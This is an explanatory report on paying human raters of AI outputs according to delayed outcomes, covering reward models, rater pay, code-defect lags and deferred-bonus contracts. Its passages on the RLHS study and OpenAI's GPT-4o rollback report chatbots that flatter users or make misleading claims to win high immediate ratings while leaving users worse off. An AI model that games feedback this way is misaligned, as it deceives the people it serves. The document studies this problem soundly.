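# Paying human raters of AI outputs according to delayed downstream outcomes

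## How AI outputs are rated and how raters are paid

Companies that develop AI models pay people, called raters, to judge the models' outputs. A rater might compare two answers from a chatbot, grade a legal summary or decide which of two pieces of code is better, and the company uses these judgments to train or evaluate a model. Raters usually earn flat pay, a set amount per hour or per task that does not depend on how good their judgments prove to be. If code that a rater approved breaks two months later, the rater's pay does not change, and the rater probably never learns about the failure.

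Some payment schemes would instead tie part of a rater's pay to what happens after someone uses the output. These schemes are meant to make raters consider problems that appear later. But pay would arrive later and depend partly on chance, and raters who will not wait for their money might leave. Much of the experimental evidence on such schemes comes from other kinds of work, such as loan screening, online piecework and forecasting.

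### From a comparison to a reward model

Raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt (the question or instruction to the model) and mark which is better, often also by how much. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Raters could prefer either response at one of three strengths or reject both as invalid, but they could not mark a tie. They also justified each choice in a sentence or two. Three to five people judged each pair independently, and over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who compared code needed work experience in software engineering.

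In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models with human feedback, Lambert distinguishes ratings, which score one response, from rankings, which compare two. In practice, almost everyone trains on the rankings, reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" responses, and keeps the ratings as supplementary data.

The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The standard link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

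$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. It depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts *r* until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, so *r* does not reflect later harms that no rater took into account. The developer then trains the main model to produce responses with high scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some methods skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the pairs, but they rely on the same choices.

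NVIDIA instructed raters of the code portion of its dataset to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on these code comparisons alone and tested it on JudgeBench's coding pairs, where it picked the correct solution only 54.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They guess that this is because JudgeBench measures only correctness, while their raters also weighed style. They did not check this, but it seems plausible. Raters can see comments and style immediately, but not a defect that surfaces three months later.

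### What raters earn, and what the checks measure

AI labs mostly hire raters through intermediaries. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the platforms that supply raters and other trainers to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Mercor alone pays around 30,000 people by the hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). A bonus tied to outcomes would therefore usually have to pass through two contracts between the rater and whoever uses the output.

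Raters' pay varies widely. In early December 2026, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour, based on 3,262 rates on 49 platforms. The same board's *AI Training Coding Jobs* put the median for coding and software evaluation at $60. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters had offered civil rights attorneys that rate. These are advertised rates, however, and they lean towards specialists. The 160 US data workers surveyed for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reported a median of $15 an hour, and often spent additional time waiting unpaid. Academic projects can pay far less. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid one cent per comparison on Amazon's piecework site Mechanical Turk. At that rate,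 a worker would have to finish a comparison every 2.4 seconds to earn $15 an hour.

Platforms disagree about whether to pay by the hour or by the task. In its guide for clients, Mercor recommends starting with hourly pay, arguing that per-task pay leads raters to rush, take shortcuts and pick the easy tasks. Mercor takes a percentage of what raters earn, so it has a financial interest in how they are paid, but its reasoning is sound regardless. The guide also lists hybrids: bonuses for volume or hours worked, caps on paid time per task, and per-task rates that vary with complexity or quality. Mercor warns that paying for quality requires an objective quality rating and will probably cause disputes. None of these options bases pay on what happens to the output afterwards.

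Projects check raters in several ways. Some set an entry test, such as the one for the image-preference dataset *HPSv3* (2025), where candidates had to match professional artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 image pairs. Others mix golden questions, which have known answers, into the regular tasks. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues say the industry relies mainly on inspection by experts. They propose showing raters some pairs twice to see whether the raters make the same choice both times.

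Platforms also monitor the work itself. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a Mercor worker who had to install monitoring software before starting. Reviewers later checked what she and her colleagues produced. Nobody told her whose model she was working on or what the project was for. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, has 900,000 workers. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) reported that a European privacy group was filing complaints about how Outlier tracks them. Scale AI rejects the allegations.

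These checks all use information available at the time of rating, either another person's judgment of the same material or a record of how the rater spent their time. This can work against a rater who looks further ahead than the others. NVIDIA's team, for example, kept only the three ratings of each pair that agreed most closely and averaged those. Suppose three raters mark one response as better (−2 on the scale) and two others, who foresee a delayed problem with it, mark the opposite (+2). The average of all five is −0.4, which rounds to a tie, and the team left ties out of reward-model training. After the filter, the pair enters training as a clear −2. Most outliers are presumably mistakes, so there is good reason to filter them, but the filter also removes ratings that differ because the rater foresaw a problem.

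### Two patches

Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a bug, and a rater has to choose between the two patches (small changes to the code) it produces. Patch A is faster and tidier and is worth 10 to the developer now, but it has a 30% chance of causing a defect within 90 days, which would subtract 20 from that value. Patch B is worth 7 now and has a 5% chance of causing the same defect.

| | Value now | Chance of defect | Expected later cost | Net value |
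|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 10 | 30% | 6 | 4 |
| Patch B | 7 | 5% | 1 | 6 |

Patch B is the better choice. But a rater may multiply later costs by some number *d*, where 1 means full weight and 0 means none. Patch A then looks worth 10 − 6*d* and patch B 7 − *d*, so the rater picks A when 3 > 5*d*, or *d* < 0.6. This number *d* is the implied discount weight, which is the weight that a rater's choices give to an expected later cost relative to an equal cost now.

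The *d* is only implied, because a choice doesn't show why the rater made it. One rater may know about the 30% risk and not care. Another may care a great deal but put the risk at 10%, in which case A looks worth 8 and B worth 6, and the rater prefers A even at full weight. A third may never have checked for the risk. All three pick patch A, so their choices look the same as that of someone with a *d* below 0.6.

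Flat pay, whether per task or per hour, gives raters no financial reason to look for hidden defects. If reading two patches takes 15 minutes and tracing how patch A affects the rest of the program takes another 15, a rater paid $15 per task who does both earns $30 an hour instead of $60. For a rater paid $60 an hour, the extra work doesn't reduce hourly earnings, provided that the client tolerates it, and clients often press for speed. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that more than half of surveyed workers with a time estimate per task said it was often too short for accurate work. Hourly pay therefore removes the financial penalty for checking, but the rater still earns the same whether they find a defect or miss it.

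Some raters also take pride in the work, and most want to stay on the project. But wanting to stay encourages them to please reviewers who also judge the patch today. Tests of diligence don't solve this problem either. Liu and colleagues model a rater who, on each pair, either gives full attention or chooses at random, and they expect unmonitored raters to choose at random more often. Inattention is a real but separate problem. A rater who attentively prefers patch A every time, because it is faster and tidier, would get a perfect score on a consistency test and still have a *d* of zero.

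It is harder to say how much immediate judgments miss in practice. The most direct evidence comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 200 people recruited online acted as shoppers. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and questioned a chatbot about products whose features were hidden. The shoppers decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The average rating of a chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell from 3.74 out of 5 to 2.65, and its regret rate was 64%. A second chatbot, trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome, had a regret rate of 23%, and its average rating barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71.

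In the first-round ratings, the two chatbots were nearly indistinguishable, with the worse one slightly ahead (3.74 against 3.69). The study is good evidence that immediate judgments can miss what comes later and that training can widen the gap between those judgments and later outcomes. However, the raters were shoppers judging their own pretend purchases, and a language model stood in for the human evaluators during training. Nobody's pay changed, so the study didn't test whether money would get raters to look ahead.

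Something similar happened in a live product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The only feedback it named was thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users, who are not paid for them, so flat pay cannot be the only reason people misjudge later consequences.

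### The outcome of an output and the performance of a model

A downstream outcome is what happens after someone uses a rated output, such as a defect turning up in merged code or a user regretting a decision. The outcome lag is the time from the rating until the payer knows the outcome well enough to pay on it. For the patches, this lag is up to 90 days.

Researchers also use "downstream" in a different sense, as when Liu and colleagues use "downstream performance" to mean how well a model does after training on the ratings. They call it an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for any one annotator's effort, and conclude that judging a rater by it is nearly impossible. Developers mix the work of many raters, often add data from AI systems, and then test the resulting model on dozens of measures. NVIDIA's dataset, for example, has at least three ratings for each of 40,476 pairs. That makes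 more than 120,000 ratings but only some 20 to 30 per rater, too few for any benchmark score to show whether one person chose well.

A defect in patch A is a much more usable signal, because it can be traced to that patch and the few people who approved it. The signal is still noisy, since patch A causes no trouble seven times out of ten, which makes the rater who chose it seem right. Somebody also has to use the patch. Many responses in training datasets are produced only for comparison. Nobody merges the code or follows the advice, so there is no outcome to base pay on unless the payer arranges one.

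### Two kinds of discounting

When pay depends on an outcome 90 days away, a second discount applies to the rater's own pay. This payment discount, *D*, is what a dollar promised for a later date is worth to the rater today. A rater with a *D* of 0.8 is indifferent between $8 now and $10 in 90 days. *D* is separate from *d*, which concerns costs that fall on other people.

There is no reason to expect how much raters discount delayed pay to track how much they care about later outcomes for users. A retired engineer with savings may value a payment due in 90 days at nearly its face value (a *D* close to 1) but not care whether a stranger's program still works months later. A younger colleague who is behind on the rent may worry about the stranger and still value the same payment at half its face value.

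*D* and *d* also play different roles. Suppose a rater receives a $10 bonus after 90 days if the chosen patch has caused no defect. Choosing B over A raises the chance of receiving the bonus from 70% to 95%, which adds $2.50 to its expected value. For a rater with a *D* of 0.5, that increase is worth $1.25 today. The bonus may well raise the *d* implied by the rater's choices, because choosing B now increases the rater's expected pay, regardless of how the rater feels about the developer. A low *D* makes the bonus a weaker incentive but does not change the rater's concern for the developer.

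Schemes that use later outcomes, or try to anticipate them, fall into three families. The most direct is the deferred bonus, extra pay that the payer settles after the outcome lag and whose amount depends on the outcome. In the second, raters state a probability, such as the chance that patch A will cause a defect within 90 days, and are paid by a proper scoring rule. Under this kind of payment formula, raters maximise their expected pay by reporting the probability they believe. The third uses audits, which are expensive, trusted checks of a sample of ratings. Payers can use audit results to set pay well before any defect has had time to appear.

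## Which later outcomes can be paid on, and how long they take

Before a payer can pay a deferred bonus, somebody has to notice the outcome and connect it to the output that the rater judged. This is easiest for code, because a repository (the shared store where a project keeps its code) holds a dated record of every later change. Most of the measurements come from studies of coding agents, which are AI systems that write code changes and submit them as pull requests for a project's maintainers to merge or reject. None of these studies paid raters by outcome, but they show how long outcomes take to appear and how hard they are to attribute.

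### Reverted and repaired code

When a user or maintainer notices a defect in merged code, someone repairs the code or reverts it (restores the earlier version). Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged pull requests from five agents for 30 days each. For 22.9% of them, someone later merged a fix that touched at least one of the same files. A language model, calibrated against two human annotators, then checked whether each fix repaired something the original change had introduced, and found such fixes for only 4.5% of the pull requests. By that measure, a payer who withheld a bonus whenever someone later fixed the same file would, in about four out of five cases, penalize a rater for a problem the original change had not introduced.

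Half of the fixes made within the 30 days came in the first week. In the same repositories over the same period, 3.7% of agents' pull requests received verified fixes, compared with 2.3% of people's, an odds ratio of 1.62.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, instead counted reverts over 90 days. By this count, maintainers reverted 6.1% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those from Devin (an agent to which developers delegate whole tasks) and 11.5% of those from people. These rates seem too high. Reverting a change should be rarer than fixing it, because it is more drastic, yet the revert rate for people's pull requests is about five times their rate of verified fixes. The longer window accounts for some of the gap. But Kraishan identified reverts by the wording of the notes that developers attach to their changes, and checked only the file that each pull request had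 changed most. Some of those reverts probably undid other people's work on the same file.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories for up to a year. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by AI agents and 2.7% of those written by people. Results differed greatly between projects. Agents' code needed more maintenance relative to human code in projects that merged more changes without review, by about 6% for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. A rater assigned patches from a project with little review would probably lose more bonuses than an equally good colleague, so a payer should compare raters within the same project.

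Tracking outcomes also cannot show how a rejected option would have turned out. When a project merges only one of two competing patches, a defect in the merged patch does not prove that the rater chose wrongly, because the other might have been worse.

### Maintenance cost

Maintainers change code to add features as well as to repair it, so a changed line is not necessarily a failure. This is a problem for a payer who might prefer to count all the later work that a piece of code causes, not just repairs. Hours would be a better measure of that work than changed lines, but repositories don't record them.

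Even a count of changed lines depends on how the analysis is done. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same lines in 88 ways. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses showed maintainers changing Devin's code sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence, but only 3 did when the analysis allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. The share of human lines that maintainers had changed by the end of 2025 was either 30.1% or 50.3%, depending on whether third-party and machine-generated files were included. A payment contract would have to fix all these choices in advance, and raters would have good reason to dispute them.

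Industry statistics often use churn, which GitClear (2024) defines as the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them. Total churn grows with output. In GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, heavy AI users produced nine times as much churn as non-users, but four to ten times as much durable code. Paying on total churn would penalise the raters of the most productive developers' code.

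### Regret, false claims and expert verdicts

Only the user can report regret, and the payer usually has to go back and ask. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. The advice did not improve it. However, well-being after two weeks depends on much besides the chatbot's advice, and two weeks is too soon to judge a decision such as changing jobs.

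*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over several sessions, asked participants directly about regret and found no significant difference between those with personalised chatbots and a control group. This may be because personalisation does not cause regret. Participants rated their chatbots as more competent with each session, whichever version they had, so a payer comparing users' judgments should collect them after similar amounts of use.

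A factual claim that proves false is easier to attribute, because the error is in the output itself. The lag depends on the claim. A payer can check a statement about a past court ruling today, but has to wait for the official figure to check a forecast of next quarter's inflation. Users who believe a false claim have no reason to complain about it, so a payer who relies on complaints will treat many errors as correct answers.

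If the outcome is an expert's verdict, the payer chooses when to get it. A tax specialist could look at a piece of advice a year later, once the tax authority has responded, and judge whether the rater should have approved it. The specialist costs money and may blame the rater for something nobody could have foreseen. Experts also disagree. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' two annotators agreed in 45 of 50 cases on whether a fix repaired the original change. That is a fairly narrow question, and verdicts on legal or medical advice would probably vary more.

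### Choosing a payment window

The payer also has to decide how long to wait before settling the bonus. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 approved patches, 100 have a defect that someone will eventually find. Of those defects, 40 appear within 30 days and 80 within 180 days.

| Payment window | Defects found | Defects still hidden | Patches that look sound | Share of those that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
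| 30 days | 40 | 60 | 960 | 6.3% |
| 180 days | 80 | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |

If the payer treats every patch without a known defect as a success, they pay bonuses on 60 defective patches with a 30-day window and on 20 with a 180-day window.

The length of the window also changes the rater's incentive. Let *F* be the share of eventual defects that appear before the cut-off, *D* the rater's discount factor for the wait, and *b* the bonus. Choosing a sound patch over one that would eventually fail is then worth *b* × *F* × *D* to the rater today. With a $10 bonus, this is $4 at 30 days (*F* = 0.4) and $8 at 180 days (*F* = 0.8) before discounting. If *D* is 0.95 for 30 days and 0.7 for 180, these fall to $3.80 and $5.60. The longer window gives the stronger incentive here unless the rater values money due in 180 days at less than half as much as money due in 30.

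The payer could keep the short window and double the bonus, which also brings the undiscounted incentive to $8, but this only works if raters can't tell early defects from late ones. An experienced engineer may well recognise that a patch will fill up a database table over three months and then crash. Under a 30-day window, defects that appear later don't affect the bonus, so that engineer loses nothing by approving the patch, however large the bonus is.

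Real defects can take far longer than this to surface. In *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Cabral, Minku and colleagues found that developers took from 1 day to more than 11 years to discover defects. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes their finding that median delays were usually near or below 90 days, and their view that waiting 90 days was a good compromise between accurate labels and current ones. However, if the median is 90 days, that wait misses half of the defects that developers eventually find. Cabral and colleagues were choosing how long to wait before training defect-prediction models, and a payer who cares mainly about late costs might reasonably wait longer.

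Researchers who train such models must already handle unfinished cases. *IRJIT*, a 2022 defect-prediction method, allows for code changes that are counted as clean when the waiting time ends but later prove defective. Online advertisers have a similar problem when a customer clicks an ad but buys only after the cut-off. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) calls this a "fake negative".

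Leaving out unfinished cases makes things worse. On day 30 of the example, the only patches with a settled outcome are the 40 that have failed, so dropping the rest would give a failure rate of 100%. Settling everyone's pay on the same date also misleads. On 31 December, a patch approved on 1 December has had 30 days to fail, and one approved on 4 July has had 180. In the example, 4% of the December patches and 8% of the July patches would have known defects, so the December rater would look twice as careful as the July rater despite doing equally good work.

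Each patch therefore needs the same follow-up time, but the payer can still pay in stages. *MTL-MHOL* (2026), a method for predicting online purchases, divides the wait into shorter periods and records that nothing happened in a period only after that period has ended. A payer could split a bonus the same way, paying $5 if a patch has no known defect after 30 days and another $5 if it still has none after 180 days.

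### What the lag costs the developer

The developer can train on a rating the day the rater submits it. If the promise of a bonus makes raters more careful, the developer benefits long before anyone settles the bonus. But the developer has no evidence of which raters judged well, or of whether the scheme is working, until the outcomes are known. With a month of rating and a 180-day outcome window, that is about seven months after rating begins.

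By the time outcomes are known, the developer may have replaced the model whose outputs the raters judged, and the new model may fail differently. Devin's code gives some idea of how quickly outcomes can change. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that maintainers changed Devin's code about as soon as human code over the whole study period, but later than human code when the pull request had merged after mid-May 2025. The tasks or projects may have changed rather than Devin, but either way, outcomes from the spring would have been a poor guide to the summer.

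Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, proves that when the total time for collecting data is fixed, waiting a moderate time for labels can produce a more accurate classifier than using immediate ones. The result covers only training, but old outcomes may keep more of their value when used to set pay, because a rater who was good at spotting untested edge cases in last year's patches can presumably still do it.

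### Archived cases

The payer can avoid the wait by using archived cases, which are older outputs whose downstream outcomes the payer knows but the rater doesn't. The payer mixes them into current work and can pay on them the same day. An experiment with loan officers did this with old loan files. *ReLiveGym* (2026) does something similar with AI agents, replaying past weeks one simulated day at a time so that no one has to wait weeks for the outcomes. In one set-up, the agent receives a record after each simulated day of what it committed to and how things turned out.

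Archived cases don't work if raters can look up the answer. Raters can easily find the later fix in a public repository, so the payer must use private material or remove whatever identifies the project. Raters may also recognise an archived case by its age, for instance if the code uses an outdated library. They could then check those cases carefully and rush through the rest.

The archive also contains only outputs that somebody used, which for code means patches that maintainers had already accepted. Raters of new outputs see plenty of bad patches that no maintainer would merge, and the archive provides little evidence of how well they handle those. Recent cases come from models like the current one, but their late defects haven't surfaced yet, and by the time a case is old enough for most of its defects to have appeared, nobody uses the model that produced it any more.

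### Early signals

A payer can also use a surrogate outcome, an early, imperfect signal that stands in for one not yet known. For code, the obvious candidate is whether maintainers merge it. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes from coding agents and concluded that merging does not reliably reflect later quality. A lack of human review may help explain this, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier work in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

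Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for other signs at the time of merging that a pull request would later need a fix. Pull requests that did and didn't need one hardly differed, except in their number of commits (separately saved changes). Within a repository, pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. The number of commits might help to predict defects, but paying raters according to it would be a mistake. They would favour patches with few commits, and a model trained on their choices could learn to save all its work in one commit without improving the code.

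Surrogates can also conflict with the outcome in ways that are hard to interpret. Kraishan searched new code for security smells, patterns such as a password written directly into the program. These appeared in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, about twice the human rate, yet Claude Code's revert rate was no higher than people's. The smells may have been harmless, or they may have been a better guide than 90 days of reverts, since security holes can go unnoticed for years.

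Fixes made in the first week are a more direct signal because they respond to real failures. But paying on them amounts to a seven-day payment window, so raters would again have no reason to care about slow defects. Payment formulas can correct for a surrogate's errors if the payer knows how often the surrogate is wrong, but learning this requires some cases with settled outcomes.

### Simulated outcomes

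The payer can also simulate the outcome. The main evidence comes from RLHS (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), the method behind the shopping study in which people regretted purchases they had at first been happy with. Liang and colleagues note that immediate feedback depends on a prediction of the outcome, which a chatbot can influence. A shopper who hears that a television has 8K resolution will be satisfied whether or not it does. In RLHS, a model simulates the user's decision and its result, and the evaluator sees the result before giving feedback. The chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated result, so exaggerating no longer earns it better feedback.

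Liang and colleagues tested this in an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting worked like the shopping study, and users could pick one of three options or none. The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user, the evaluator and the outcomes. Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,200 test cases.

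The researchers compared users' satisfaction with their true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. They trained the chatbots with PPO, which uses a reward model, and with DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons. These are the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

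| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbots earned almost perfect ratings while leaving users worse off than if they had bought nothing. Simulated outcomes raised utility to 0.18, which is positive but still far from 1. The simulator didn't have to be very good, since PPO still reached a utility of 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself. In the restaurant and course settings, which used Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, and simulated outcomes raised utility.

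The human study tested Llama-3-8B chatbots trained with DPO in ten marketplace scenarios, with ten people per chatbot in each. The researchers counted buyers as regretting a purchase if they chose to return the item. Mean true utility was −0.16 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 for the RLHS chatbot. People's immediate ratings of the RLHS chatbot correlated with true utility, while their ratings of the other chatbot showed no significant correlation.

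Liang and colleagues also checked whether Llama-3.1-70B was a fair substitute for human evaluators. In ten scenarios with 30 people each, its preferences always matched the majority's, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios are few, and comparing against the majority leaves out the individual disagreements that matter when each person's pay is at stake.

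In one failure case from the RLHS paper, a shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The RLHS chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only suitable option and did not mention a $770 model that also had adjustable racks. The shopper bought the $950 model, which met the requirement. In this version of RLHS, the evaluator learned only about the item the shopper had bought, so the simulated outcome looked fine. Similarly, a payer who sees only what happened to the merged patch can't tell whether an alternative would have been better.

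Outcomes for code would also be much harder to simulate. In the marketplace, a table lists every product's true features, so the simulator only has to look up whether the television has 8K resolution. To simulate a patch's next 90 days, it would have to find the defect, and a developer with a tool that could do this reliably would need the rater much less. If the tool were unreliable and raters' pay depended on it, they would learn to look only for the defects it catches.

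RLHS also differs from outcome pay in that evaluators learn the outcome before they rate, so they don't have to predict anything. With a deferred bonus, raters still have to make a prediction, and they earn more if it turns out to be right. Participants in the main human study all earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work, whatever they bought and however they rated the chatbot.

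## Bonuses paid later

The effect of a deferred bonus depends on its exact terms and on how heavily raters discount delayed pay (their payment discount *D*). The experimental evidence comes from outside AI, mainly from Indian loan officers who judged old loan applications and online workers who pressed keys for ten minutes.

### The contract

Suppose a rater earns an hourly wage for reading patches and approving or rejecting each one. The payer adds a $10 bonus for each approved patch if no defect appears within 90 days, and nothing otherwise. For each rejection, the payer adds a guaranteed $5.

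The payer needs to offer the $5 for rejections because nobody uses a rejected patch, so it has no outcome to pay on. A rater who cared only about money would approve every patch if rejections earned nothing, since any approved patch might earn $10, and would reject every patch without reading it if rejections earned $10.

The sure payment also determines how cautious the rater is. If a patch has a probability *p* of holding up, approving it earns *p* × $10 on average, which is more than $5 when *p* is above 50%. That threshold is right for patch A from the earlier example. The patch is worth 10 to the developer and a defect would cause a loss of 20, so using it is worthwhile as long as the chance of a defect is below 50%. Patch B is worth only 7, so the developer should use it only if the chance of a defect is below 35%, and a rater would apply the same limit if the sure payment were $6.50.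 If the sure payment is the same for all patches, raters will be somewhat too lenient with low-value patches and too strict with high-value ones.

A payer could pay for rejections immediately, since there is no outcome to wait for, but this would distort the rater's choice. To a rater with a *D* of 0.8, the later $10 is worth only $8 today, so approving beats $5 today only if *p* is above 62.5%. This rater would reject a version of patch A with a 40% chance of a defect, even though the developer would have been glad to use it. Someone who saw only these choices would conclude that the rater gives later costs more than full weight (an implied discount weight *d* of 1.33), when the rater is only impatient for the money. A rater with a *D* below 0.5 would never approve anything.

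If both payments arrive on day 90, *D* shrinks them equally, so the dividing line stays at 50% for every rater, however impatient. The payer should therefore delay payments for rejections too, even though this seems needlessly unkind.

### Paying for the wait

Paying everything on the same day corrects the dividing line between approving and rejecting, but the wait still weakens the incentive to check carefully. Suppose 80% of patches are sound. A rater who approves all of them unread earns $8 per patch on average. A rater who traces every patch through the program and catches all the bad ones earns $9, because rejecting a bad patch pays $5 and approving it pays nothing. Checking therefore earns an extra $1 per patch, which is worth only *D* × $1 to the rater because of the wait.

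The hourly wage covers the rater's time, but tracing code is tedious. If the rater would pay 70 cents to avoid it, checking is worthwhile when *D* is 0.8 and the check is worth 80 cents, but not when *D* is 0.5 and it is worth only 50 cents.

More generally, for a rater who would otherwise approve everything and whose checks are always right, the gain from checking a patch is

$$D \times (1 - s) \times (r + L)$$

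where *s* is the share of patches that are sound, *r* is the payment for rejecting one, and *L* is any penalty for approving one that fails (zero so far). The bonus doesn't appear in this formula. Raising it from $10 to $20 while leaving the sure payment at $5 would do nothing to make this rater check, because the rater already collects the bonus on every sound patch. It would also move the dividing line to 25%, so that raters approved patches that would probably fail.

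To offset the wait, the payer has to multiply every payment by 1/*D*:

| *D* for 90 days | Multiply by | Bonus | Payment for rejecting | Average cost per patch, careful rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $9.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | $11.11 | $5.56 | $10.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | $12.50 | $6.25 | $11.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $20.00 | $10.00 | $18.00 |

Delaying bonuses is expensive. A developer who promises $12.50 in 90 days to get the effect of $10 today is in effect borrowing from its raters at about 147% a year. The developer also can't see each rater's *D*. A $20 bonus set for a rater with a *D* of 0.5 is worth $19 to one with a *D* of 0.95, who would have worked just as hard for much less. Archived cases avoid the problem because the developer can settle them the same day.

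Some of the discount may come from distrust rather than impatience. A rater who suspects that the platform will close their account before day 90 has good reason to discount the promised bonus. In that case, placing the money with a third party might raise *D* more cheaply than offering a larger bonus.

### Loan officers and old loan files

The closest test of such a contract comes from banking. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) recruited 206 loan officers from Indian commercial banks, typically with ten years' experience. The officers made 14,369 decisions on 676 real applications for small-business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. The lender that supplied the applications already had at least nine months of repayment records for the loans it had made, but the officers saw only what the lender had known when each application arrived.

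Because the loan outcomes were already known, the researchers could pay the same outcome-based bonus either immediately or three months later. In live lending, outcome-based pay always comes late, so it is hard to separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the incentive.

Each session had six files: four loans that the borrower had repaid on schedule, one that had gone bad, and one application that the lender had turned down. The officers didn't know this ratio. For each session, the researchers assigned every officer a contract at random. These are the main three, in rupees per file, with two further columns that follow from the payments:

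| Contract | Approve, loan performs | Approve, loan defaults | Decline | Approve if chance of repayment is above | Gain from declining a bad loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Strong | 50 | −100 | 0 | 67% | 100 |
| Volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | Always | −20 |

The weak contract has the same structure as the $10 and $5 contract for patches. The strong one multiplies the reward for catching a bad loan by ten, mostly through the penalty for approving one. An officer who approved all six files unread would have earned 120 rupees under the volume contract, 80 under the weak one and nothing under the strong one, in addition to the 100 rupees everyone received for attending. The median officer earned about 125 rupees an hour at work.

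In many sessions, officers also had to pay for information. They started with 108 rupees and paid 3 for each section of a file beyond the basic details, keeping whatever they didn't spend. The amount they spent gave the researchers a measure of effort.

### What strong incentives changed

When pay was immediate, officers caught 28% of the bad loans and approved 78% of the good ones under the weak contract. They caught 39% and approved 75% under the strong contract, and caught 19% and approved 87% under the volume contract.

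Overall accuracy hardly varied, with officers making the right decision 64% of the time under both the weak and the strong contract and 65% under the volume contract. Approving every loan would have been right about 67% of the time. But this measure counts refusing a good loan and approving one that defaults as equal errors, and defaults cost the bank far more. Average profit per approved loan was $693 under the weak contract, $801 under the strong one and $648 under the volume one. Tests of outcome pay for raters should similarly weight errors by the harm they cause, because accuracy alone would not have shown most of the difference between these contracts.

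Cole and colleagues estimate that strong incentives made officers 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan, after adjusting for the officers' age, rank and similar characteristics. When they compared the same officer across sessions and the same file across officers, the drop was 6.3 points and not statistically significant. Strong incentives probably helped officers catch bad loans, but the effect may well be smaller than 11 points. The estimated gain in profit was $149 to $176 per approved loan, about 3% of the size of a typical loan.

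Volume pay raised approvals by about 8 points. Agarwal and Ben-David had earlier found more risk-taking and worse loans when a US bank began to reward volume, so the effect is not limited to the laboratory. Officers on volume pay still turned down about one application in six, although each refusal cost them 20 rupees. Cole and colleagues suggest that they were thinking of their careers or reputations. Raters may well behave similarly, which would make flat pay less harmful than a purely financial model predicts.

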